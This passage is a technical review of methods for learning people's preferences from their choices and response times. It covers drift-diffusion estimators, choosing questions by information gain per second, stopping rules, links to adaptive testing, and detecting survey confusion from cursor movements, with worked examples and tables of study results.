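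If the learner starts with 16 options and keeps half in each phase, it needs four phases, leaving eight options, then four, two and one. Response times affect which options remain and therefore affect later questions. They also determine how many questions fit into the budget.

The researchers tried two ways of setting the frequencies in step 2. Both aim to make the least certain comparison between surviving options as precise as possible. The "transductive" design assumes that all answers are equally reliable. The "hard-query" design favours questions whose options are nearly tied under the current estimate.

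The researchers first tested the estimators on artificial problems with ten options, five features and 50 questions. As the questions got easier, the choice-only estimator with the transductive design got worse at finding the best option, even though the options were further apart. The hard-query design reduced this problem for moderately easy questions, but only because the researchers gave it the true preferences. The estimator that used both choices and response times did better than both, and it improved as the questions got easier.

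The main test used three existing datasets:

- 42 people had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one of the two foods in the chosen pair at random. Each person's problem had between 31 and 95 options.
- 31 people had compared snacks with a fixed reference snack, giving 17 options.
- 39 people had compared snacks with each other, giving 21 options.

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's choices and response times, then let the learner question a simulated version of that participant 300 times for each method and budget. With the transductive design, the learner that used times picked the wrong option less often than the one that used only choices, in all three datasets. The hard-query design did worse than both because it relied on early estimates that were often wrong, and because the near-ties it asked about took longer to answer,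 so it could ask fewer questions. Full response times, which include non-decision time, worked about as well as decision times alone. This matters in practice because a computer can record only full response times.

These simulated people follow the model that the estimator assumes, so they are never distracted, don't speed up with practice, and don't become more or less cautious. The simulations therefore show how much response times could help a learner if real people behaved the same way, using realistic values for the model's parameters. The researchers also tuned the share of options to drop and the size of the buffer by hand, and found that the share affected performance. A live system would have to set both before knowing the person. The researchers name lapses of attention as a limitation, and suggest using eye movements to detect them and developing algorithms that decide when to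 use response times.

### Relaxing the model

Later papers also combine choices and times but drop some of these assumptions. They all analyse previously collected or simulated data rather than choosing questions during a session.

#### Different accounts of the decision

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* starts from the same ratio, but doesn't need repeated answers to each question. For a candidate value g of the ratio, each answer incurs a penalty of

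tg²/2 - cg

The program finds the preference parameters that minimise the average penalty over all answers. The minimum for a single answer is at g = c/t, and for many answers to one question it is at the average choice divided by the average time. When the questions differ, their answers depend on the same parameters, so the program can estimate them even if each question appears just once. For the standard drift-diffusion model, minimising the penalty gives the same result as maximising the joint likelihood.

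The advantage appears when the standard model is wrong. In some tasks errors are faster than correct answers, and psychologists explain this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of at zero. The likelihood then becomes too complicated to use and depends on how the starting points vary. But the ratio is still v/a, so the same penalty works without knowing the starting points. The proof does require the starting points to average zero, which a person who leans towards waiting before reading each offer would violate.

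The method also covers race models, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach its barrier is chosen. These models use a different formula for the ratio and can handle questions with more than two options.

#### Errors in the expected time

When people rarely see the same question twice, a program has to predict the average time for each question from a model, and the prediction may be off. Any error then affects the estimated preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a way to reduce this effect. Their method has three steps:

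1. Make a rough estimate of each preference, for example from choices alone.
2. Make a rough estimate of how long each question takes on average.
3. Estimate the preferences again, using the gap between actual and expected times to correct the choices.

If the rough preference and the expected time are both 10% too high, dividing the average choice by the expected time gives a preference about 9% too low. With the correction in step 3 and enough data, the final estimate is only about 0.9% too high. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors, so it is small whenever both are moderate.

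This correction deals with errors in estimating the average time, but not with causes of slowness that the model leaves out. If people take longer over one kind of offer because the text is harder to read, the ratio of choice to time no longer equals the strength of preference, even if the average time is estimated perfectly. The method does tolerate small errors in the assumed non-decision time, which would cover reading time if it were roughly constant.

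Sawarni and colleagues also proved that the error of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, while the error of their own estimate grows much more slowly. They tested their method on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images made by AI models from written descriptions. Their method had lower errors than the choice-only method and the uncorrected one. But for the image test, they treated the scores from an existing model as the true preferences and generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test used no human response times.

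#### Speed relative to similar answers

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among comparable answers, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences, without specifying the exact relationship between time and preference. It groups answers, for example by person, and ranks them by speed within each group. If someone answers three questions in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the program looks for utilities that give the chosen option the largest lead in the first question and the smallest in the third. Someone who took twice as long on every question would produce the same ranking.

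To record which option the person chose, the program adds an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero to the bottom of each ranking. Every chosen option's lead should then rank above zero, which means the chosen option should have the higher utility. If a group has only one answer, there are no speeds to compare, and the method reduces to ordinary logit. A researcher can therefore discard a doubtful time and keep the choice.

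In simulations where some groups were faster than others, the method matched the choice-only estimate with 61% to 83% as much data, depending on how the researchers generated the times. When they shuffled the times, it did worse. A regression that assumed a fixed formula linking time to preference and ignored the differences in pace did worse than the choice-only estimate. This supports comparing each person with their own baseline, though the ranking is of little use until they have given a few answers.

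#### Where people look

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, added an eye tracker. In a laboratory, 30 people compared mobile phone contracts described by several criteria while the tracker recorded how long they looked at each one. The value of a contract is the sum of the values of its features, and the program computes a posterior for these values from the choices, the response times and the looking times. In one version of the model, the average response time is

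exp(-(c₁ × difference in value + c₂))

where c₁ captures how strongly a person speeds up as the contracts move apart, and c₂ captures their usual pace. The program estimates both along with the values, so it doesn't need to assume that everyone has the same pace.

The model treats choices, response times and looking times as independent once the values are known. This assumption agrees with the drift-diffusion model for choices and response times, but it is doubtful for response times and looking times, because the time spent looking at the criteria is part of the response time. Counting this looking time twice makes the posterior narrower than it should be.

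Jiang and colleagues describe attention as a sign that a criterion is important, but in their model people look longer at a criterion when the two contracts differ little on it. Either could be true, depending on the person. But because the model uses the same c₁ for response times and looking times, it can't describe someone who decides slowly when contracts are close in value and looks longest at the criteria where they differ most.

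#### People with different preferences

Pooling answers from many people can give a better prior for the next person, but it can also get the average preference wrong when people differ. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer option A, with a drift of 0.8, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of -2.5. If a = 1, about 58% of answers favour A, and estimating the drift as if everyone were identical gives an average of 0.17. The true average is -0.19, in favour of B, and collecting more answers would not correct the error.

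*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recovers the true average preference of anonymous people who answer one question each, by weighting each answer by a function of its decision time and averaging the results. With a = 1, an answer after 0.3 seconds has a weight of about 2.3, one after a second about 0.16, and one after two seconds almost zero. Fast answers come disproportionately from people with strong preferences, and the larger weights make up for each of these people having only one vote.

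This makes the method vulnerable to careless clicking. An accidental answer after 0.1 seconds has a weight of 9, equal to the combined weight of nearly 60 one-second answers. The method also assumes that everyone has the same barrier a, which it estimates from the response times. If caution varies, people who are merely hasty will appear to have strong preferences.

Sun, Xu and Wei's *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses the case of a new person whose preferences differ from those of everyone in the existing data. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a short list of someone's answers and predict the next one, with no further training for each person. They proved that a simplified, single-layer transformer given only choices can be left with an error for some new people, however many examples it receives.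 Adding response times removes this error if the times follow the drift-diffusion model and the program can average them over several people with the same preferences.

In their simulations, which used a larger network, response times raised the network's accuracy from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, for people similar to them. Response times were therefore most useful when the program had little relevant training data.

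### Gains with recorded response times

Many of these results depend on times that a computer generated. The table shows what happened when the times came from people.

| Method | People and task | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* | 100 people choosing between money today and $10 later | 7.5% of new choices predicted wrongly | 6.3% |
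| *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | 98 people making the same kind of choice, pooled anonymously | Similarity to the average preference of 0.993 to 0.994, where 1 is perfect | 0.998 |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, tested on unfamiliar groups with 16 examples | 63.1% of choices predicted correctly | 70.5% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 crowdworkers comparing answers written by AI models | Baseline | No improvement |

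The first gain is about half a mistake per person, from about 3 wrong predictions in 40 to about 2.5. The program already had 100 choices from each person, so the times could add little. They had a clearer effect on the estimates. For almost 90% of people, the version with times gave a higher discount factor, which means greater patience. Since that version also predicted slightly better, estimates from choices alone may understate patience in this task.

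The same data also show that real response times varied less than the drift-diffusion model predicts. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average, but at a tie the model puts only about 82% of times in that range. A likely reason is that the recorded times include non-decision time, which is fairly constant.

Sun and colleagues found that, for unfamiliar groups, response times helped more when there were more examples. The gain was 2.4 percentage points with four examples, 4.2 with eight and 7.4 with 16. A few response times are probably too noisy to help much, especially if the program doesn't yet know the usual pace. So in a session of seven or eight questions, a gain of a few percentage points may be more realistic than the large improvements in simulations.

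Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers' times may have failed because much of the recorded time had nothing to do with the choice. Besides choosing the better answer, the workers had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers in several categories and justify their choice. A designer could avoid this problem, but grouping the answers by worker did not solve it. Agreement between workers was a better guide to strength of preference. Using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points, but it requires several people to judge the same question, so it can't replace response times in a session with one person.

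As a control in this experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues gave their method random rankings of preference strength, and it still beat their main choice-only baseline on new comparisons from the same dataset. The ranking procedure evidently helped to prevent overfitting even when the rankings were meaningless. To show that response times contain information, researchers should therefore compare their method with the same method run on shuffled times, as well as with one that doesn't use times.

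The studies share some of their data. The 98 people in the second row of the table come from the same experiment as the 100 in the first, and the 42 people who chose between foods are also the largest group whose data were used in the bandit simulations. Jiang and colleagues studied another 30 people comparing phone contracts, and report that models with both behavioural cues matched people's preferences better than models with fewer. Questions depended on earlier response times only in the bandit study, where the people were simulated.

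## Choosing the next question and how fine to make it

In the running example, the most likely value of k is 0.005 after a fast choice of the $40 and 0.015 after a slow one. To make use of that difference, a cue-adaptive protocol needs a rule for choosing the next question. Most adaptive systems follow the same four steps, although they usually apply them to answers alone:

1. Score every candidate question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences.
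2. Ask the question with the highest score.
3. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.
4. Stop when the best remaining score falls below a threshold, or after a fixed number of questions.

### Information gain

The usual score is information gain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H(k), which is the sum of -p log₂ p over the possible values of k, where p is the probability of each value. Entropy is zero when one value is certain, and 2 bits when four values are equally likely. The information gain of a question is

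H(k) - Σ P(y) H(k | y)

where y runs over the possible answers, P(y) is the current probability of each answer, and H(k | y) is the entropy that would remain after it. At the start of the example, the $40 question has a gain of 0.49 bits if the program uses only the choice, so its answer should lower the entropy from 2 bits to about 1.51 on average.

The gain also equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy it would still have if k were known. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict because k is unknown, not because the person answers erratically. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a program that learns to sort words into positive and negative. They point out that asking about a neutral word like "table" is a waste, because the answer is unpredictable whatever the program has learned.

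The table gives the gain from each possible next question under each of the two posteriors calculated earlier. The gain counts only the information in the next choice.

| Next offer in 30 days, against $25 today | Gain after a fast choice of $40 (bits) | Gain after a slow choice of $40 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| $35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| $40 again | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| $50 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

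After the fast choice, the next question mainly needs to distinguish k = 0.005 from k = 0.015. The $35 offer does this better than the $30 offer. A person with k = 0.005 accepts it 90% of the time, and a person with k = 0.015 only 41% of the time. The $30 offer's indifference point of 0.007 lies between the two values, but it is so close to 0.005 that a person with that k would refuse the offer about 39% of the time.

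After the slow choice, the main contrast is between 0.015 and 0.025, so the best question has an indifference point near 0.02. The $40 question scores highest, but people may remember their last answer and repeat it, which the model doesn't account for. Offers of $38 and $42 have almost the same gain, so it is more practical to use one of those instead.

Several systems from 2026 choose questions this way. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use information gain to find out how someone would like an AI assistant to answer, for example with more detail or with worked examples. Their program learns from other people's profiles which preferences tend to go together, then asks a new user about five of 15 criteria. When two simulated users answered the same question differently, the program gave them different next questions 39% to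 62% of the time. The final responses matched users' preferences better than those of a system trained by reinforcement learning (80.8% against 68.5%). Most of the improvement came from the learned correlations, though, and choosing questions adaptively saved only about one additional question per session.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much its answer should help predict the person's answers to other questions, rather than by how much it reveals about the preference parameters. This avoids asking about details of the person's values that would not affect any of those predictions. Both systems adapt to answers alone, as do DOSE and a related procedure called DEEP.

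### Gain per second

The rule can use response times in two ways. The program can count how long the next answer takes as data, which raises the expected gain, and it can divide the gain by the time the answer is expected to take. These two changes tend to favor different questions.

If the program learns only from choices, it favours questions near indifference, which are also the slowest to answer. Their slowness limited the hard-query design in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. Dividing information by response time penalises near-ties, but they still score higher than easy questions. In the earlier table of weights, a choice yields 1.00 unit of information about the drift per second at a tie and about 0.15 units per second at a drift of 2.

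If the program also records response times, an answer gives one unit of information about the drift for each second spent deciding, whether the question is easy or hard. Easy questions are then no longer at a disadvantage, and in the running example they are better, because a larger delayed payment makes the drift more sensitive to k.

The next table shows the effect after the fast choice of $40. The gains per second include an assumed extra half second per answer for reading the offer and pressing the button.

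| Next offer | Average decision time (seconds) | Gain per second, choice only | Gain from choice and time (bits) | Gain per second, choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| $35 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| $40 again | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| $50 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A program that uses only choices should ask about $35, while one that also uses response times and wants to save the person's time should ask about $50. Nearly everyone with k = 0.005 or 0.015 accepts the $50, so the choice hardly distinguishes them, but those with k = 0.005 decide in 0.27 seconds on average and those with k = 0.015 in 0.50 seconds. The slow case changes similarly. With times included, $50 and $40 both have a gain of about 0.19 bits, and the decision about $50 is quicker. The advice to ask a finer question after a slow answer therefore assumes that the program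 will learn mainly from the next choice rather than its timing.

If followed literally, the timed rule leads to ever larger offers and ever smaller differences in decision time. At $80, the model predicts an average decision time of 0.11 seconds for k = 0.005 and 0.17 seconds for k = 0.015. Ordinary variation in how fast people read and click would hide that difference. A safer program would allow for this variation in non-decision time when it calculates the gain from a question, which would make very easy questions less attractive.

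#### Measured costs of different questions

Test designers have used gain per second for some time. *Utilizing Response Time Distributions for Item Selection in CAT* notes that adaptive tests that ignore time can give some people a series of very time-consuming questions, and proposes choosing the question with the most information per unit of time. Choe, Kern and Chang (2018) describe evidence that this reduces the time needed for a fixed-length test with minimal loss of accuracy.

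Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to preferences in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*. They estimated the cost of different questions about hotels by having people on Amazon Mechanical Turk answer them. The program then chose the question with the most information per unit of cost. It plans only one question ahead. They acknowledge that this can do arbitrarily worse than planning several questions together, but longer plans are hard to compute.

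Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did something similar with words. They timed online participants (83 for selection questions and 63 for rankings) but ran the learning with simulated people based on existing ratings. The total times below come from multiplying their averages.

| Question | Average time | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word as positive or negative | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
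| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Learning from rankings takes 85% fewer questions than learning from labels but only about 42% less time, and picking one word from four is slightly quicker overall. The researchers calculated that, in their interface, rankings became more efficient as words were added, up to the maximum of ten, while selections were most efficient with three. Choosing questions by information per second cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone. When they assumed different response times, the best question was a selection from two words.

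The program uses the average time people need to answer each type and size of question. These averages are the same for everyone, so the program does not respond to a particular person's hesitation. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues list adapting to the user's state during the session as future work.

### Matching granularity to the reason for a slow answer

Information gain can compare a fine question with a coarse one only if the model includes the right explanations for the slow answer. If near-ties are the only explanation in the model, every slow answer leads to questions near the indifference point. Each way of changing the granularity suits a different explanation.

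Finer steps suit a near-tie, but each answer adds little information. After the slow choice of $40, the entropy is about 1.2 bits and the best question has a gain of 0.16 bits, so settling which of the four values is right would take about eight more answers at that rate. Distinguishing closer values takes far more answers. A person with k = 0.019 accepts the $40 about 55% of the time and a person with k = 0.021 about 45% of the time, so reaching ten-to-one odds between them would take roughly 130 answers. Response times would not help, because the two people take almost exactly the same time to decide.

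**Coarser steps** are useful when the person may have misread the offers. A question about $80 reveals almost nothing about k, since a person with any of the four values should accept it at least 94% of the time, but it does test whether the person understands the task. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they misread the offers and are answering at random. If they refuse the $80, confusion becomes almost certain, and the program should explain the offer before asking anything else. If they accept, the chance of confusion falls to about 5%. An ordinary information-gain rule would never select this question because it scores only information about k, so the designer has to include confusion as one of the program's unknowns.

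A coarse question is also sensible after an interruption, because it helps the person get back into the task without much effort. But if the program detects that the phone rang, it can ask the question it would have asked anyway.

**An "about equal" answer** lets people report a near-tie directly. Suppose someone gives this answer whenever the present values are within $2 of each other. If they give it for the $40 question, their k is between about 0.016 and 0.025, a range that would take several forced choices to establish. But the $2 threshold is unknown and probably differs between people. Someone who is confused or tired may also choose "about equal" to get to the next question, so a slow "about equal" is weaker evidence of a tie than a slow answer followed by consistent choices. The option is most useful once the person has shown that they understand the offers.

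An indifferent answer can mean something else in other systems. In the program by Bose and colleagues, users can be indifferent to a whole criterion, such as how many analogies an explanation contains, meaning that it doesn't matter to them. But someone who finds $25 today and $40 in 30 days about equal may care a great deal about both money and delay.

**Rankings** suit people who are slow because they are studying the options. They have already partly compared the options, and ranking several on one screen can capture more of what they have learned. In the study of words, ranking four words and marking the cut-off allowed 120 possible answers, compared with two for a single label. But the researchers estimated that ranking ten words would take about 44 seconds, which makes it a poor follow-up for someone who is slow because they are tired or confused. A ranking also forces a choice between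 two nearly tied options, although the person's other comparisons may be informative.

**Asking about attributes instead of whole items** suits people who don't yet know what they want, or who answer slowly because the options contain a lot to read. For example, a program could first ask whether someone prefers hiking or biking, instead of showing two complete holiday packages.

Evidence on when to switch from asking about attributes to asking about particular items comes from conversational recommendation systems. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 328 people choose between possible replies in eight conversations. Participants mostly preferred attribute questions, such as what kinds of films the user likes, when the user's wishes were still vague. They increasingly preferred questions about particular films as the user's wishes became more specific. Only 21% thought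 attribute questions were enough in every situation, and only 25% thought item questions were.

These participants judged which question would work best, so the study did not measure whether the switch led to more accurate estimates. The researchers then trained a system to choose the type of question from the content of the conversation, without using timing. A slow answer might still help such a system, for example by showing that someone who has named a favourite film finds two similar films hard to compare. The system could then return to asking about attributes, but it would first need to rule out a near-tie, because someone who likes both films about equally does not need simpler questions.

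A question can also focus on one attribute while still showing whole options. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied people who teach a robot by demonstration, for instance how to carry a cup of coffee. If the demonstrations leave it unclear how far the robot should stay from people, the robot shows two movements that differ in that distance and tells the user what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, starting from what the demonstrations had left unclear improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. The method does not use response times. It would suit a person who is slow because the options differ in too many ways, although telling people what to focus on may change what they choose.

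### When to stop

Xu and colleagues stop asking questions when the largest gain available from any remaining question falls below a set fraction of its initial value. On recorded answers from the World Values Survey, their program stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in predictions that it achieved with a person's full set of answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

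In the running example, the best gain at the start is about 0.5 bits. With a threshold of 40% of that gain, a program that scores only the next choice would continue after the fast answer, where the best gain is 0.30 bits, and stop after the slow one, where it is 0.16. But the entropy is similar in the two cases, at about 1.4 bits after the fast answer and 1.2 after the slow one. A low gain can mean that the remaining questions are too noisy to help, even though the person's preferences are still uncertain. The designer should therefore report the remaining uncertainty along with the estimate.

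#### Stopping when the decision would not change

Another approach is to check whether more answers could change the program's recommendation. Suppose it has to choose between $25 today and $45 in 30 days for someone. The $45 is worth $31.03 today at k = 0.015 and $25.71 at k = 0.025, so it is the better choice either way. The program can stop asking questions even though it doesn't know which value of k fits the person.

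If the decision is about $40 instead, the better choice depends on k. The $40 is worth $2.59 more than the $25 at k = 0.015, but $2.14 less at k = 0.025. After the slow choice, the $40 is better on average, but there is a 27% chance that k is 0.025 and a very small chance that it is 0.05. Choosing the $40 without asking more questions would cost the person about 61 cents on average compared with knowing k exactly, so further questions can't be worth more than that to them. If the time needed to answer the remaining questions is worth more than 61 cents to them, the program should stop.

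Calvo Pascual and Mazurek build a similar rule into a program that finds the best of several options. After every answer, the program reranks the options and compares the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. This puts the questions most likely to affect the decision first and postpones comparisons between weak options. The program stops once there is at most a 10% chance that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best option. In the main simulations, the leader was more than 5% worse in at most 9.5% of the runs that stopped this way.

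The guarantee holds only if the analysis includes the earlier data used to choose each question, a condition that matters for cue-adaptive protocols. If a program picks a question because the last answer was slow, the selection of that question carries information about the person. A researcher who then estimates k from the person's choices alone can get the wrong posterior. The researcher therefore has to include the response times in the model, even if their main purpose was to select questions.

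### Response times in adaptive testing

An early method in which each response time can affect the next question comes from educational testing. An adaptive test estimates a person's ability after each answer and picks the next question to suit it. In *Using response times for item selection in adaptive testing*, van der Linden (2008) added response times to this process and applied the method to an adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test. He reports that adding them substantially improved the ability estimates.

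The method works roughly as follows:

1. Data from earlier test takers show how difficult each question is, how long it usually takes, and how speed and ability are related in the population.
2. Each new response time updates the estimate of the person's speed.
3. The estimated speed, together with its relation to ability, gives a new prior for the person's ability.
4. The program combines this prior with the person's right and wrong answers, then chooses the next question.

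van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, explains the model behind these steps. The logarithm of the response time equals the time the question usually demands, minus the person's speed, plus random noise. If a question usually takes 60 seconds and a person keeps answering such questions in 40, the model treats them as fast. In this model, speed means the pace at which the person answers during the test, not how quickly they can think.

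How well a person's speed predicts their ability depends on the correlation between the two. Van der Linden lists correlations from -0.65 to 0.30 for different tests. Knowing someone's speed exactly would remove only 9% of the variance in ability at a correlation of 0.30, and 42% at -0.65. Because the sign varies, a program cannot assume that fast people are more able. Van der Linden suggests that able people speed up when time is short and slow down when there is plenty of it.

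#### What carries over to preferences

The same steps carry over directly to preference elicitation, because none of them requires answers to be right or wrong. A program can update the posterior after each response time and use it to choose the next question. Separating the effects of people and questions also helps, because the program can learn from earlier participants that one offer takes longer to read than another, and learn during the session that a particular person is slow in general.

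But testing and preference elicitation use different parts of the response time. In testing, a person's general speed is informative because it correlates with ability. In preference elicitation, the most informative part under the drift-diffusion model is what remains after allowing for the person's pace and the length of the question, since an unusually slow answer suggests a near-tie. Van der Linden's model treats that remainder as random noise. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes this model as a way of measuring people, not an account of how they arrive at an answer.

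A difficult test question is difficult for most people, so earlier test takers' results can show how hard it is. The difficulty of a preference question depends more on who is answering. The $40 question is hard for someone with k near 0.02 but easy for someone with k = 0.005 or 0.05. The program can learn from other people how long the offer takes to read, but not how close it is to a tie for the person answering.

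Personality questionnaires offer a closer parallel, because they have no correct answers either. Van der Linden describes a model by Ferrando and Lorenzo-Seva in which response time depends on the distance between the person's trait and the question's position on the same scale. With a positive coefficient, the equation makes answers slowest when that distance is zero, just as answers about delayed payments are slowest at the indifference point. (He describes the hypothesis as predicting longer times at greater distances, which appears to reverse the direction.) A preference program could add such a term to the model of pace and question length, and so use both sources of information.

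It would also have to drop the assumption that a person's speed stays constant. In the professional accounting exam that van der Linden discusses, answers took close to a minute on average, and the largest average delay at the start was only 1.3 seconds. But in the choices between holiday packages, people sped up so much with practice that a program assuming constant speed would begin asking finer questions before they were used to the task.

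## Detecting confusion and offering help

When a person has misread the offer, the program has to notice the misreading and explain the offer, because a finer or coarser question won't help. Most systems that try to do this during a session come from surveys about facts.

### The cues and how to measure them

The simplest cue is inactivity. The others need more recording.

| Cue | What the program counts | Causes other than confusion |
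|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | Seconds without typing or clicking | Reading, thinking, an interruption |
| Hovering | Pauses of the cursor longer than a set limit, and their total length | Resting the hand while reading |
| Cursor reversals | Changes of direction, usually between up and down | Comparing the options |
| Disfluent speech | Ums, pauses, restarts and corrections | Habit, planning a long answer |
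| Skin conductance | Change in the skin's conductance since the question appeared | Stress, excitement |

Each measure depends on the designer's choices. Counting vertical reversals makes sense for a list of answers, but if "$25 today" and "$40 in 30 days" appear side by side, the program should count horizontal reversals. Interruptions such as phone calls also affect the measures differently, since a call adds only one to the number of hovers but its whole length to the total hovering time.

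Liu and colleagues added skin conductance, hoping to detect strain before it affected behaviour. People sweat more when they are aroused, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Two electrodes on the hand that isn't holding the mouse measure the change.

### How well cursor movements predict difficulty

*Using mouse movements to predict web survey response difficulty* (Horwitz, Kreuter and Conrad, 2017) describes a laboratory study that varied question difficulty and confirmed the differences with participants' ratings. Certain cursor movements were highly predictive of difficulty and added considerable information beyond response times. But the researchers classified the movements by hand, which a live system can't do.

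Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Question Difficulty in Web Surveys*, automated the measurement and moved it to a real online survey about jobs and education in Germany. Three questions had a harder version, which about half the participants received at random. One harder version had wordier answer options, and the other two listed the options in shuffled order. The researchers then used statistical models to predict which version each person had seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

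| Question | Response time only | All cursor measures and response time | The same, adjusted for the person's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of employment (complex wording) | 64.8% | 61.0% | 65.9% |
| Position at work (shuffled options) | 55.7% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Education (shuffled options) | 56.4% | 56.2% | 58.9% |

The adjustment used eight other questions that had no harder version. From these, the researchers predicted how each person would normally move the cursor, then kept only the differences from that prediction. For the two shuffled questions, they also corrected for the position of the chosen answer, since reaching a distant option takes a longer movement. Without the adjustment, the cursor measures added no information beyond response time.

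These accuracies are too low for a system that interrupts people. The best model for the employment question recognised 74% of the complex versions, but also flagged 44% of the simple ones. If only one question in ten were confusing, about five in six of its alarms would be false. The models may detect confusion somewhat better than this suggests, because some people probably found the complex version easy, and the researchers would have counted a correct "not confused" as an error.

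*Classification ensembles for multivariate functional data with application to mouse movements* (2022) used the same survey but compared the whole path of the cursor, along with its speed and acceleration, instead of a few counts. Accuracy rose to 68% for the complex wording and to 77% for the question about position at work.

The second figure is hard to interpret because shuffling the options moves the answers around the screen, and the winning model relied partly on how far the cursor moved vertically. The model may have learned where people's answers were rather than whether they struggled to find them. The gain for complex wording doesn't have this problem, but it is only about two percentage points.

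### Telling one kind of difficulty from another

A program that detects difficulty still needs to know the cause before it can choose a response. In *Detecting Respondent Burden in Online Surveys*, Leipold, Kieslich and colleagues (2024) tested whether cursor movements can be used to tell causes apart. They analysed 292 people's answers to eight general knowledge questions. Each question had versions with rarer words, with wrong options more similar to the right one, and with extra sentences that made the text longer but no harder. They predicted that rarer words would mainly cause hovering and similar options mainly reversals.

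| Change to the question | Extra response time | Extra hovers | Extra vertical reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer words | 2.2 seconds | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| More similar options | 1.8 seconds | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Longer text | 4.1 seconds | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Every change increased every measure. On average, the results fit the predicted pattern, since rare words increased hovering more than similar options did, and similar options increased reversals more than rare words did. But the two causes differ by only about 0.13 hovers and 0.12 reversals per question, while the standard deviations are about 2 hovers and 4 reversals. These differences are too small for a program to tell why one person is having difficulty with one question.

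Longer text had the largest effect on all three measures, even though it didn't make correct answers less likely. So a program has to allow for the question as well as the person, as it does with response times. For now, the cues seem more useful for testing a questionnaire in advance, when a designer can average over hundreds of people and rewrite a question that makes many of them hover.

### Hesitant speech and looking away

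There is little evidence on opinions, and some of it comes from spoken interviews. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions*, recorded interviews with 42 Dutch students, by telephone or face to face. Seven questions were about facts, such as how many paid side jobs the student had held, and eleven were about opinions on asylum seekers and illegal immigrants.

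Opinions have no correct answers, so the researchers looked at whether students changed their answers. Students changed 9.8% of their disfluent first answers before the next question, compared with 2.1% of their fluent ones. After the interview, they answered most of the questions again on paper, this time with definitions. When the interviewer had not already clarified a question, students changed 32.1% of disfluent answers and 21.9% of fluent ones.

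Looking away from the interviewer also predicted immediate changes (24.7% against 4.3%), but it didn't predict changes on the paper questionnaire. Looking away and disfluency together may be more informative than either alone. In the face-to-face interviews, 9 of the 36 exchanges with both cues produced unreliable answers, compared with 7 of 75 with disfluency alone and 2 of 191 with neither. These counts are small, and Schober and colleagues treat them cautiously.

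Disfluency is too common to be used alone as a trigger for offering help. Students were disfluent in about half of all exchanges and kept nine in ten of their disfluent first answers, so a program that offered help after every "um" would interrupt too often.

People also hesitate more openly when the listener can help. Half the interviewers could explain what a question meant, while the other half could give only neutral replies, such as repeating it. At least one disfluency occurred in 55% of exchanges with the first group and 44% with the second, and students looked away during 25% of their answers to the first group and 11% to the second. This may be partly because the helpful interviews were longer. Still, if a program measures someone's normal behaviour before it starts offering help, that baseline may no longer apply afterwards.

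### Showing a definition after a pause

The foundational test of a system that reacts to hesitation in web surveys is the second experiment by Conrad and colleagues. Its 114 participants, half under 35 and half over 65, answered ten questions about fictional households and purchases. Five questions involved straightforward cases and five involved complicated ones, such as a daughter who lives in a college dormitory. Each person used one of five interfaces. Accuracy on straightforward cases was about 95%, so the differences below come from the complicated ones.

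| When the definition appeared | Correct on complicated cases | Satisfaction (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24% | 2.39 |
| On request | 35% | 3.40 |
| On request, or after a pause that was the same for everyone | 48% | 2.89 |
| On request, or after a pause that depended on age group | 58% | 2.50 |
| Always | 70% | 2.63 |

The researchers set the pauses by timing people who had answered without definitions. They chose the 40th percentile, the time by which 40% of answers had come in, because simple and complicated cases differed most at that point. The age-specific version applied the same rule to younger and older people separately, so younger people waited less time for a definition than older people did.

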